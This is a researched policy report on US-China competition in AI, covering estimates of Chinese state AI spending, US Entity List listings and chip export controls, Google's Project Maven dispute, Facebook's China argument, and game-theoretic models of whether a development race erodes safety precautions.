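In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, said that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020. Jamieson did not say that the money would come from the government or go to research. Commentators nonetheless compared the $70 billion with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research.

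In December 2019 Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, produced a much lower estimate for CSET. China's finance ministry did not report AI spending separately, so they took its totals for 2018 and estimated what share of each went to AI:

AI spending = (total for each category × AI share), added up over all categories

| Category | Total, 2018 | Estimated AI share |
|---|---|---|
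| Basic research | $9.4 billion | 1–3% |
| Applied research and development | $53.9 billion | 3–10% |
| Military research and development | up to $27 billion | 1–10% |

The National Natural Science Foundation of China is the country's largest funder of basic research. A search of grant titles and summaries for terms such as "machine learning" put AI's share of its grants at 3.1%. Under the foundation's own categories, the share was 1.2% for AI alone and 3.2% for AI and automation together.

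For applied research, Acharya and Arnold examined 40 government calls for proposals, which described 594 projects. Only 22 clearly involved AI, or 85 under a looser definition that included robotics and "smart" systems. These projects accounted for 3% of the funding under the first definition and 13% under the second. Acharya and Arnold lowered the upper figure to 10% because many of the additional projects would spend most of their money on machinery.

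The military figure is the least reliable. The finance ministry left $44.8 billion of its science and technology spending unexplained. Acharya and Arnold assumed that all of it could be military and that about 60% of the military spending went to research and development. They also had to assume that the armed forces devoted roughly the same share to AI as civilian agencies did.

The researchers estimated that the whole government spent $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion on AI research. They had very little confidence in the exact limits of that range and asked readers not to use the figures for individual categories on their own. They were much more confident that the total was not in the tens of billions. The finance ministry's totals support that conclusion, since an AI research budget of $70 billion would have exceeded the $63.3 billion China reported for civilian public research and development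 in all fields.

The US government, including the Pentagon, planned to spend about $5 billion on AI research in the 2020 financial year, which is within the range for Chinese state spending. Baidu and Tencent together spent $7.1 billion on all research and development in 2019.

Besides funding research, the Chinese state bought AI products and invested in AI businesses. Government bodies buy about $5.6 billion of AI products a year, according to *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024). Acharya and Arnold estimated, on generous assumptions, that guidance funds invested between $2 billion and $8 billion in AI businesses in 2018. Adding these figures to the research estimate gives roughly $10 billion to $22 billion a year. This total is crude because the figures cover different periods and leave out tax breaks and cheap land, but it is far below $70 billion.

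### Did China have an advantage in data and engineers?

Kai-Fu Lee expected data and competent engineers to give China the advantage in applying AI. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, drew on Lee's book for the Belfer Center essay, in which they compared China's position in data to Saudi Arabia's in oil. They noted that China produced 185,000 computer-science graduates a year, compared with 65,000 in the United States. They argued that China's government, laws and public attitudes to privacy all favoured its companies. They expected that, on the existing path, the United States would keep a narrow lead for five years and China would then pass it.

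*What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian 2019) reported that Jeffrey Ding, who led research on China at Oxford University's Center for the Governance of AI, thought such claims were exaggerated. In June 2019, Ding testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. He argued that the United States had better research and led in the foundations of AI, such as chips, and that China was not about to overtake it. Allison and Schmidt cite this testimony for the Chinese plan's targets but reach nearly the opposite conclusion.

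They disagreed partly about which evidence mattered. Allison and Schmidt relied heavily on numbers of users, graduates and patents, and on products already in use, but accepted that America would keep its lead in advanced chips. In its November 2019 report, the commission took a position between the two. It rated China highly for data and for applying AI quickly, but found it weak in chips and talent, according to TechNode (2019).

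Chinese companies had plenty of data, but much of it was unsuitable for the leading research of 2019. Tencent's payment records could help it judge who would repay a loan, but could not be used to train a model to write. Language models needed large amounts of ordinary text, which American labs had, and those labs' game-playing programs generated their own data by playing.

Lee, Allison and Schmidt have a stronger case on facial recognition. The Chinese authorities gave four leading companies access to a database of more than 1.4 billion citizens' photographs, and Chinese teams took the top five places in a 2018 international competition. Beraja and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that government purchases of facial recognition had encouraged innovation. But Allison and Schmidt repeat an investor's estimate that Chinese companies had a million times more images than American ones.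 This is hard to believe, because if an American company had only a million images, a Chinese rival would need a trillion.

China also had an advantage in engineers, but it is easy to overstate. China had about four times as many people as the United States but fewer than three times as many computer-science graduates. Allison and Schmidt wrote that four in five Chinese students abroad now returned home. But in MacroPolo's 2019 sample of the researchers whom the big labs most wanted, most Chinese graduates who had gone on to American graduate schools had stayed to work. Ding was therefore right about 2019, but the share working in China had risen sharply by 2022, which was closer to the trend Allison and Schmidt described.

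The Chinese state probably helped Baidu and Tencent most by protecting them from foreign competition. It blocked Google's search engine and Facebook's social network, which would have competed directly with Baidu's search business and Tencent's WeChat. Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes China's internet boom in the mid-2010s partly to this protection and to rivalry between local governments to attract technology companies. The protection began well before the 2017 plan, and the profits helped pay for both companies' AI labs.

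Protection from foreign competition may also have reduced the pressure on Chinese companies to do expensive research. Baidu's main threats came from Chinese apps such as WeChat, not from a rival with Google's research budget.

### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between civilian organisations and the armed forces. In the 2017 plan, the State Council called for regular contact between companies, universities, research institutes and the defence industry. It wanted AI to support military command, war games and equipment, and it wanted military technology to reach civilian businesses.

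China's armed forces were interested in AI because they hoped to equal and then surpass the US military during a period of rapid technical change, according to *Chinese Military Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), testimony from the Washington think tank CNAS. An earlier CNAS study (2019) found that most of China's leaders regarded greater military use of AI as inevitable. Some business leaders were uneasy, including Jack Ma, Alibaba's chairman, who told the World Economic Forum in January 2019 that competition over AI could lead to war.

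The plan mostly encourages companies, so it shows what the government wanted but not which companies took part or how much they did. A place on the national team does not prove that a company worked with the military either, since the ministry's rules for the platforms never mention the armed forces.

In January 2018 Baidu set up a joint laboratory for command-and-control technology with an institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company. This is stronger evidence of a tie to the defence industry than a general policy, because the State Council had named command and control as a military use of AI. But the laboratory's existence does not show how much Baidu contributed or whether the armed forces used the results.

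There seems to be less evidence from before 2020 about whether Tencent did military work. Chinese defence contracts are often secret, so it may have done work that was never made public. Its technical capabilities alone are weak evidence that it did, because much of the technology in question, such as cloud computing and image recognition, has ordinary commercial uses.

CSET later examined more than 18,300 published contracts from the Chinese armed forces and identified 273 companies that supplied them with AI equipment, the South China Morning Post reported. It concluded that China might be spending as much as the United States on military AI, or more. MIT Technology Review had formed the opposite impression from CSET's 2019 estimate, which suggested that most of China's AI research money was civilian while most of America's was for defence. The 2019 comparison relied on the weakest part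 of that estimate, and the contract study covered equipment purchases as well as research, so neither firmly establishes which country spends more on military AI.

### Did the support work?

The most detailed evidence of state support is about guidance funds. Beraja and colleagues traced the investments of 1,863 government funds, including those made through up to four layers of other funds. By mid-2023 the funds had total capital of $912 billion, and 23% of their investment went to AI companies.

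That would be about $210 billion, or $21 billion a year if spread evenly over a decade, far above Acharya and Arnold's estimate of $2 billion to $8 billion for 2018. The definition of an AI company probably explains much of the difference. Beraja and colleagues identified 1.4 million AI companies across China from keywords in business registrations. Many of those companies must have done little AI research, and an investment in one could pay for an office or a sales team.

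Government funds invested in AI companies that had produced less software than those chosen by private investors. By 2023 the government-backed companies had increased their software output by 500%, according to *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary from Stanford's SCCEI. Their output grew faster than that of the privately backed companies, which still produced more software in total.

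Fast growth is easier from a low base. A company that goes from two software products to twelve grows by 500%, while one that goes from ten to forty grows by only 300% but adds three times as many products. A count of products also doesn't measure their quality.

The government funds seem to have influenced private investors. Of the AI companies that received both government and private money, 71% received the government's first. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had picked the company directly than when the money had come through another fund, which suggests that they valued the government's choice as well as its money. They may have seen it as a sign that the company was good, or that it would receive government contracts. SCCEI considers it unclear whether the results justified the expense.

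Broader studies reach mixed conclusions. Chan, Smith and colleagues, in *China's evolving industrial policy for AI*, expect state support for research, talent, computing and applications to speed up China's progress. DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026), in *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, credit industrial policy with impressive gains in technology and manufacturing, but their study covers many industries besides AI. They also found corruption and short-term thinking in local guidance funds, and costs that the government shifted onto companies, where they are hard to measure.

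None of this research isolates the effect of state support on Baidu or Tencent. Both were large companies with AI labs before the 2017 plan, and nobody can observe what they would have built without it.

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which China's leaders favour growth or control depending on the state of the economy and how far behind they believe the country is. Local governments have less to spend than they did in 2017, and the number of new guidance funds fell from an average of 238 a year between 2013 and 2018 to 115 a year from 2019. Some earlier competition between officials was wasteful. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, local governments raced to build data centres to meet official targets, often without checking that the local grid could supply them, and the central government now wants to send work to the underused ones.

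## How did the US government respond to Chinese competition?

In 2019 the US government cut several of China's best-known AI and computing companies off from American technology, but not Baidu or Tencent. It also wanted more help from American technology companies. Google had recently pulled out of a military AI project, and for much of the year it denied that it was helping China's army.

### How the Entity List works

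The government's main tool was the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the committee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that an organisation has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. It can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. The bureau, which runs the list for Commerce, doesn't have to consult the public first. Its listing of Huawei took effect five days before the official text appeared in print.

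Listing a company restricts what others may supply to it, but doesn't freeze its assets or stop it from selling to Americans. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the restriction applies to suppliers of any nationality, anywhere, if the goods, software or technology fall under US export rules. Those rules cover anything shipped from the United States and anything of American origin. In 2019 they also covered most foreign-made goods sent to China if controlled American parts made up more than 25% of their value.

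Published research and freely available code were exempt, so a listed company could still download BERT or PyTorch, but an American supplier needed a licence to ship that company a server.

### The listings of 2019

The Bureau of Industry and Security used the list against Chinese technology companies three times that year, on different grounds each time.

| Effective date | Organisations | Stated grounds |
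|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Huawei and 68 affiliates outside the United States | alleged violations of sanctions on Iran |
| 24 June | Sugon, three related chip companies and a military computing institute | supercomputers with military uses |
| 9 October | 20 police organisations in Xinjiang and eight technology companies | human rights abuses against Uighurs and other Muslim minorities |

The case against Huawei rested on a criminal indictment in New York. Prosecutors accused the company of supplying Iran with goods, technology and banking services from the United States without a licence, which Huawei denied. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Federal Register Notices 2019* (2019), the bureau listed affiliates in 26 countries and territories because it expected Huawei to buy through them otherwise, and it added another 46 affiliates in August. It also issued a temporary licence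 for some dealings with Huawei and renewed it in November. President Trump said in May that Huawei might be part of a trade deal with China, which made it harder to see the listing purely as a matter of law or security.

The listing had large gaps at first. Within weeks, American chipmakers, including Micron, had resumed some sales to Huawei after concluding that products they made abroad fell outside the rules. TSMC could still make Huawei's Ascend 910 AI chip in Taiwan. The US government blocked most such manufacturing in May 2020 by extending the rules to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American equipment.

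The June listings involved the computing most similar to what AI labs used. Their targets were helping to build exascale supercomputers, which can do at least 10^18 calculations a second. The Federal Register (2019) explains that Sugon had publicly acknowledged that its machines had military users, and that a research institute of China's army owned the computing institute in Wuxi. A third organisation in the exascale programme, the National University of Defense Technology, had been on the list since 2015. It had used American processors in supercomputers that US officials believed were used to simulate nuclear explosions.

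In October the Bureau of Industry and Security added companies whose main business was AI to its Entity List. SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu made facial recognition software, iFlytek specialised in speech, and Hikvision and Dahua made surveillance cameras. *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) accuses the listed police organisations of taking part in mass arbitrary detention and "high-technology surveillance" in Xinjiang, and the companies of enabling such activities. The bureau would normally refuse export licences, but would consider some items case by case, such as equipment that protects against chemical agents.

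China's government condemned the listings and accused the United States of interfering in its internal affairs and supporting terrorists, according to *Understanding the Entities Listing in the Context of U.S.-China AI Competition* (Carter and Crumpler, 2019). The bureau had announced the listings days before a round of trade talks but denied that the two were connected.

By the end of October, six of the fifteen companies on China's "national team" for AI were on the Entity List: Huawei, Hikvision, iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime and Yitu. The team included companies that worked closely with the police, and those were the most likely to be on both lists. This explains the overlap more simply than a US plan to list the team's members one by one. The bureau did not mention competition in AI in its published reasons for the October listings, though officials may still have welcomed the effect on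 China's AI industry.

### Baidu and Tencent's chips

Baidu and Tencent were not on the Entity List, so they could keep buying Nvidia's GPUs for commercial use, as Facebook did. American export controls therefore cannot explain why Baidu trained ERNIE 2.0 on 64 GPUs in the same month that Facebook published a model trained on 1,024.

The listings showed both companies how quickly they could lose their chip supply. Baidu already had some reason to want an alternative, since it had announced its Kunlun chip ten months before Huawei was listed in May 2019. The listing gave it a much stronger reason. But Kunlun depended on a foreign factory, and later US restrictions on Huawei's chips showed that this alternative was not safe either.

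### Google and Project Maven

The government had more trouble deciding what it could expect from American companies. In April 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used neural networks to identify objects such as vehicles in drone video, because analysts had far more footage than they could watch. Google provided software and engineering help, and said the system flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses only.

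Gizmodo reported Google's involvement in March 2018. Thousands of employees then signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asking the company to leave the project and promise never to build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019.

Pichai also published AI principles under which Google would not build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, but would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a large Pentagon cloud contract, saying that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required security certifications.

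Google announced an AI research centre in Beijing in December 2017. It described the centre as a small group doing basic research. In August 2018 The Intercept revealed that Google was also developing a censored search engine for China, called Dragonfly. Google told a Senate hearing in July 2019 that it had ended that project.

Critics saw Google as willing to work in China but not for the US military. On 14 March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, the most senior US military officer, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military, and added that "indirect" might be too weak a word. Google replied that it did not work with the Chinese military and that it worked with the Pentagon on cybersecurity, recruitment and healthcare. Later that month Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met President Trump, who then said Pichai was fully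 committed to the American military.

On 14 July the investor Peter Thiel made a stronger version of the accusation at a conference in Washington. He asked whether foreign intelligence agencies had infiltrated DeepMind, and whether Google's managers believed that Chinese intelligence had infiltrated the whole company. He called Google's choices "seemingly treasonous" and wanted the FBI and CIA to investigate. Google repeated its denial. Ten days later Steven Mnuchin, the treasury secretary, said that he and Trump had looked into Google's work in China and had found no cause for concern.

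| Claim | Public evidence in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Google gave up a Pentagon AI project | Google confirmed it |
| Google did AI research in Beijing | Google announced it |
| Google developed a censored search engine for China | leaked documents, and Google's later statement that it had ended the work |
| Google's work in China helped the Chinese military | Dunford's judgement, without a specific example |
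| Chinese intelligence had infiltrated Google | none; Thiel put it as a question |

Thiel had interests on several sides of this contest. He sat on Facebook's board, had been an early investor in DeepMind, and was among OpenAI's original backers. He had also co-founded Palantir, which sold data-analysis software to the armed forces and reportedly took over some of the work on Maven. He offered no evidence for his claims, though his interests do not make them false.

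Dunford's concern deserves more attention because, under military-civil fusion, work done at a laboratory in Beijing might reach China's armed forces without Google's knowledge. But Google made BERT freely available worldwide, so closing its Beijing centre would not have kept the model from the Chinese military. The centre could still give researchers experience that they could take to another employer.

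That argument applied at least as well to Microsoft, which had run a much larger research lab in Beijing since 1998. In April 2019 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft researchers had written three papers with people affiliated with the National University of Defense Technology, the military university on the Entity List. Joint papers were legal, because published research is exempt from the export rules, but they were more specific evidence than anything Dunford had cited about Google. In October Microsoft won the Pentagon's largest cloud contract.

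### Contracts and a commission

The Trump administration's first general policy on AI was modest. In February 2019 Trump signed an executive order that created the American AI Initiative but provided no new money. He told agencies to give AI priority in their research budgets, open more of their data and computers to researchers, and help set technical standards. He also wanted to protect American AI from "strategic competitors", though the order does not name China.

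The Pentagon's Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract was worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The winner would provide computing and storage for the whole department, from offices to units in the field. The Pentagon wanted the system partly so that it could use AI on data it kept in many separate places. Amazon was the favourite, but the Pentagon chose Microsoft on 25 October 2019.

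Microsoft had also faced protests from its staff. Its president, Brad Smith, responded in October 2018 that the company would keep selling technology to the military and that employees who objected could ask to work on something else. Microsoft could therefore compete for contracts that Google had given up.

Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $10 billion, the JEDI contract would have brought Microsoft an average of $1 billion a year, less than 1% of its revenue, and the Pentagon had guaranteed only $1 million. Winning did more for Microsoft's reputation as a cloud provider. Amazon sued, arguing that Trump had turned the Pentagon against it because he disliked its founder, Jeff Bezos. In April 2020 the Pentagon's inspector general found no sign of pressure on the staff who had judged the bids, but could not determine whether the White House had interfered, because officials had declined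 to answer some questions. A court had already halted the work. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021, so the contract contributed almost nothing to the competition with China.

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI through the defence law of August 2018, which also gave the Entity List its present legal basis. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the commission. His deputy was Robert Work, who had set up Project Maven while at the Pentagon. The commissioners concluded in their interim report of November 2019 that the United States still led in AI but that China was catching up. They wanted more government money for research, faster use of AI in defence and intelligence, more effort to train and recruit specialists, better protection of American technology, and closer work with allies.

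The commission's 15 members included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andrew Moore of Google's cloud business, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Safra Catz of Oracle. They knew far more about AI and large data centres than most officials, but their companies sold cloud computing to the government and stood to gain if it spent more on AI. Schmidt still advised Alphabet and owned a great deal of its stock. The commission's view of China therefore needed support from people with less at stake. In 2019 Jeffrey Ding, who was one of them, agreed at least that the United States led China in AI.

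Google moved back towards working with the Pentagon sooner than its critics expected. At the commission's conference in November 2019, Kent Walker, Google's senior lawyer, said that the company was eager to do more defence work. In December 2022, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle each won a share of the cloud contract that replaced JEDI. In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, who announced the new principles, wrote that democracies should lead in AI at a time of global competition, which was close to what Google's critics had told it in 2019.

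### Facebook's use of China

After several privacy scandals at Facebook, politicians were discussing new regulation and even a break-up of the company, which owned Instagram and WhatsApp. When Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, testified to the Senate in April 2018, a photographer captured his notes. If a senator proposed a break-up, he was to answer that American technology companies were a key national asset and that a "break up strengthens Chinese companies". During the hearing, he warned that strict rules on facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

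Facebook cited Chinese competition more often in 2019. In May Chris Hughes, one of its founders, called for the company's break-up in the New York Times. A week later Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, said that people also worried about the power of Chinese technology companies, and that those companies would not be broken up. In October Zuckerberg told an audience at Georgetown University that six of the world's ten largest internet platforms were now Chinese. The same month he defended Facebook's planned digital currency, Libra, to Congress by pointing out that China was preparing its own.

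The legal scholar Tim Wu had already disputed Facebook's argument in a December 2018 New York Times essay, *Don't Fall for Facebook's China Argument*. He compared it to the fear of Japan in the 1970s and 1980s. Japan's government backed a few large companies, while the US government brought antitrust cases against IBM and broke up the telephone company AT&T. Wu credited those cases with making room for new American industries, including independent software and internet services, in which the companies Japan had backed never caught up. He argued that protecting Facebook from competition would weaken the United States.

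One historical comparison can't settle the question, and AI research does favour large companies. But the sums involved in 2019 were small for Facebook. The GPUs on which it trained RoBERTa would have cost 0.03% of its revenue that year, which it could easily have afforded without Instagram and WhatsApp. Even the hardware for GPT-4 would have cost about 5% of Facebook's capital spending in 2019. Zuckerberg's count of platforms was also weak evidence, because most of the Chinese ones had grown large in China, where the government had excluded Facebook and breaking it up would not have helped them.

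TikTok was the important exception, because it competed with Facebook for users in the United States and elsewhere. The Federal Trade Commission sued in 2020 to separate Instagram and WhatsApp from Facebook, and a federal judge ruled against the agency in November 2025, partly because TikTok had become a strong rival. The judge had to decide whether the company still had a monopoly, not whether breaking it up would help China.

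### From companies to chips

The Entity List could not keep advanced chips away from Chinese AI companies in general, because it worked one organisation at a time. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to restrict the chips themselves. The test depended mainly on a chip's total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

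The original rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that also had very fast links to other chips. Nvidia's V100, which Facebook and Baidu had both used in 2019, scores 125 × 16 = 2,000, so it would not have needed a licence. Its successor, the A100, scores about 5,000 and did need one. The controls now applied to Baidu and Tencent, although neither was on the Entity List. Nvidia designed versions with slower links for Chinese customers, and in October 2023 the bureau tightened the rule to cover those chips.

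Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how the controls have since grown overall, with several reversals. The Biden administration introduced a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, but four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the system. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, in January 2026 the bureau stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. It would consider each application individually, provided that American customers had enough chips and an independent laboratory had tested the shipment. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 limit.

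The US also traded relief from its controls for concessions from China. In September 2025 the bureau extended Entity List restrictions to companies majority-owned by organisations on the list, so it would no longer have had to name affiliates one by one, as it had with Huawei's. Six weeks later it suspended the change for a year, and China in return suspended new controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025).

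### The Pentagon's list

The Pentagon later put Tencent and Baidu on a different list, which it has published since 2021 and which names "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. It added Tencent in January 2025, as Zhou reported in *US adds Tencent, CATL to list of Chinese firms* (2025), and Tencent called this a mistake. It added Baidu and Alibaba in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD of aiding China's military* (2026). The Pentagon had posted a version naming both companies in February but withdrew it within minutes.

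The Chinese military companies list bars the Pentagon from contracting directly with listed companies from 30 June 2026, and from buying their products through others a year later, as Stan (2026) explained in *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies list*. It does not stop anyone from selling chips to these companies, but it serves as a warning to investors that stronger measures might follow. Another law discouraged lobbying firms from working for listed companies, and many dropped their Chinese clients. Alibaba won a ruling on this lobbying ban in October 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026).

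The Pentagon published little evidence for listing Baidu as a Chinese military company. The *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives the Pentagon's case in two sentences, which state that Baidu is indirectly affiliated with the commission that oversees China's state-owned companies and is affiliated with the industry ministry. The Pentagon did not explain what either affiliation consisted of. The industry ministry regulates the internet business, so any large Chinese internet company has to deal with it. The notice does not mention Baidu's 2018 joint laboratory with a state defence company, which would have been better evidence. The listing therefore shows that Baidu met a broad legal definition, but adds little to what was already known about its military work.

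### Chinese companies in foreign data centres

Chip controls left a gap for cloud computing. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in Malaysia or Singapore, because the chips never entered China. Its foreign subsidiaries needed a licence to buy chips, but someone else could own the chips and rent them out. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, the licence requirement dated from November 2023, and the bureau reminded exporters of it in May 2026.

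On 19 November 2026 the bureau began requiring a licence for advanced chips when the exporter knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. "Significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) above 12 million, which is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, or six times the computing power that Facebook used for RoBERTa. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing linked chips among several buildings. Those already above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

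This is strict by current standards. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would take about 50 years to do the computing that went into xAI's Grok 4. A Chinese company could use them to run finished models or do experiments, but not to train a leading model. The company might combine capacity from several unconnected operators for smaller jobs, but a large training run needs fast links between its chips.

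Sellers must also get licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where US officials see a higher risk of diversion to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) links the timing to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplied computing to Chinese customers and that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump acknowledged that the Treasury and Commerce departments disagreed over how quickly to act against it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which is unusual for a regulation that Commerce enforces.

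## Was it a race, and did it endanger safety?

American politicians and executives often described competition with China in AI as a race, and journalists used the same word for competition among the labs. A race in the strict sense has a finish line, a prize that goes mostly to the winner, and competitors who can go faster by taking less care. Competitors in such a race may end up reckless even if they would all prefer to be careful.

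The 2019 competition did not fit this definition well. Search, advertising and cloud computing had no finish line, and several companies could profit from the same advance. For example, Google used BERT to improve its search engine, and Facebook screened posts with a model built on the same method. The human score on the GLUE leaderboard was something like a finish line, but Microsoft held first place for only about a month after passing it.

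The pursuit of AGI was more like a race, because one lab could reach it first and OpenAI expected it to be worth far more than any ordinary product. But nobody knew how far off it was, or how much less a second AGI would be worth if it arrived six months later.

The labs also had little safety to give up for speed. A program that played Dota 2 couldn't do much damage, and the main fears about GPT-2 were propaganda and spam. The main reason to worry about a race in 2019 was therefore what the same labs might do later with more powerful systems.

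### A model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out what could happen if all the conditions for a race held. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference.

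A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, so µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which is decisive if µ is 0.1 but rarely matters if µ is 10.

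Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. One example has two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2.

Suppose neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, and both take full precautions. Each has a 50% chance of winning, and the winner's AI is certain to work. If one team cuts its safety level from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 55%, but its AI then has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Its chance of building a successful AI falls slightly, from 50% to 49.4%, so neither team has a reason to cut its precautions, and the risk of disaster is zero.

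If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, each sets its safety at half its capability. A team with the maximum capability of 2 still takes full precautions, but one with a capability of 0.6 chooses a safety level of only 0.3. Low safety can hurt a team only if it wins, and a weak team seldom does. The winner's capability averages 1.33, so its safety averages 0.67 and the risk of disaster is 33%.

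If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger one always wins, but it can afford only as much safety as its lead allows:

leader's safety = lead ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. If it chose 0.5, its rival could win with any safety level below 0.1. The rival would do so, because at full enmity it prefers even a small chance of its own success to letting the leader win. The lead is less than 1 in three quarters of such contests, and the average risk is 42%.

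More information makes things worse here because teams can learn when recklessness would benefit them. A team that knows nothing has to base its choice on the average contest, in which full precautions are best. If it learns that it is weak, or that its rival is close behind, it has a reason to cut precautions. A leader that learns it is far ahead has no such reason, but it would have taken full precautions without the information too.

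The model's formulas give these risks for other cases:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Less enmity, fewer teams and a greater role for skill usually make the outcome safer. The last row is an exception to the pattern on information, because teams that know everything are safer than teams that know only their own capability when enmity and µ are both low. Extra teams can also reduce the risk slightly when skill matters a lot and teams keep their capabilities private, since at least one team is then likely to be skilled enough not to take risks.

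The contest leaves the teams themselves worse off. A formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives each team in the first row an expected payoff of 0.50 if both take full precautions, but only 0.29 when they know each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams build trust, share technology and merge.

### How well did the model fit the labs?

In 2019 the labs knew a good deal about each other's current abilities because they published papers and scores. But they did not know how hard AGI would be or which methods would lead to it. Armstrong and colleagues thought this sort of ignorance was close to the safest case they considered. If so, the danger would grow as the labs learned more about what AGI required.

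The model leaves out some of the main ways the labs competed. It fixes each team's capability, so a team cannot hire better researchers or buy more chips. Microsoft responded to Google's lead by spending $1 billion, which did not require anyone to drop a precaution. The model's contest also happens only once, with no minor accidents along the way that might persuade teams to slow down.

*To regulate or not* (2019), released in the same month as the Microsoft deal, addresses part of this. It models a race over many rounds, in which careful developers spend more and move more slowly, while careless ones risk a setback that wipes out their gains. Whether carelessness is worthwhile depends on how likely a setback is and how long the race lasts. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, readers of Armstrong and colleagues' paper raised two other omissions. Their model has no regulator,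 and it treats safety purely as a burden, although a product needs some precautions to work.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that competition can endanger safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race game in which unsafe development was faster. They responded to their opponent's latest move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. However, the players had none of the lawyers, customers or reputations that restrain a company.

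It is also unclear how many teams to count. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. Only a handful of companies were training the largest models, so counting all 72 as serious competitors would greatly exaggerate the danger.

### The dispute over "arms race"

Critics of the race framing worried that talk of a race could create one. A government that believes its rival is racing has a reason to race too, whether or not the belief is true. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, such talk raises enmity. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of race rhetoric from those of a real race, and warned that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance and make conflict more likely.

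In *The Frame Problem*, a 2019 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Heather Roff, a researcher on the ethics of military technology, objected to the word "arms" in "arms race". She argued that AI is a broad set of techniques with mostly civilian uses, and that countries do not stockpile it like missiles. In her view, calling the competition an arms race misdescribes it and encourages governments to treat ordinary commercial research as a threat.

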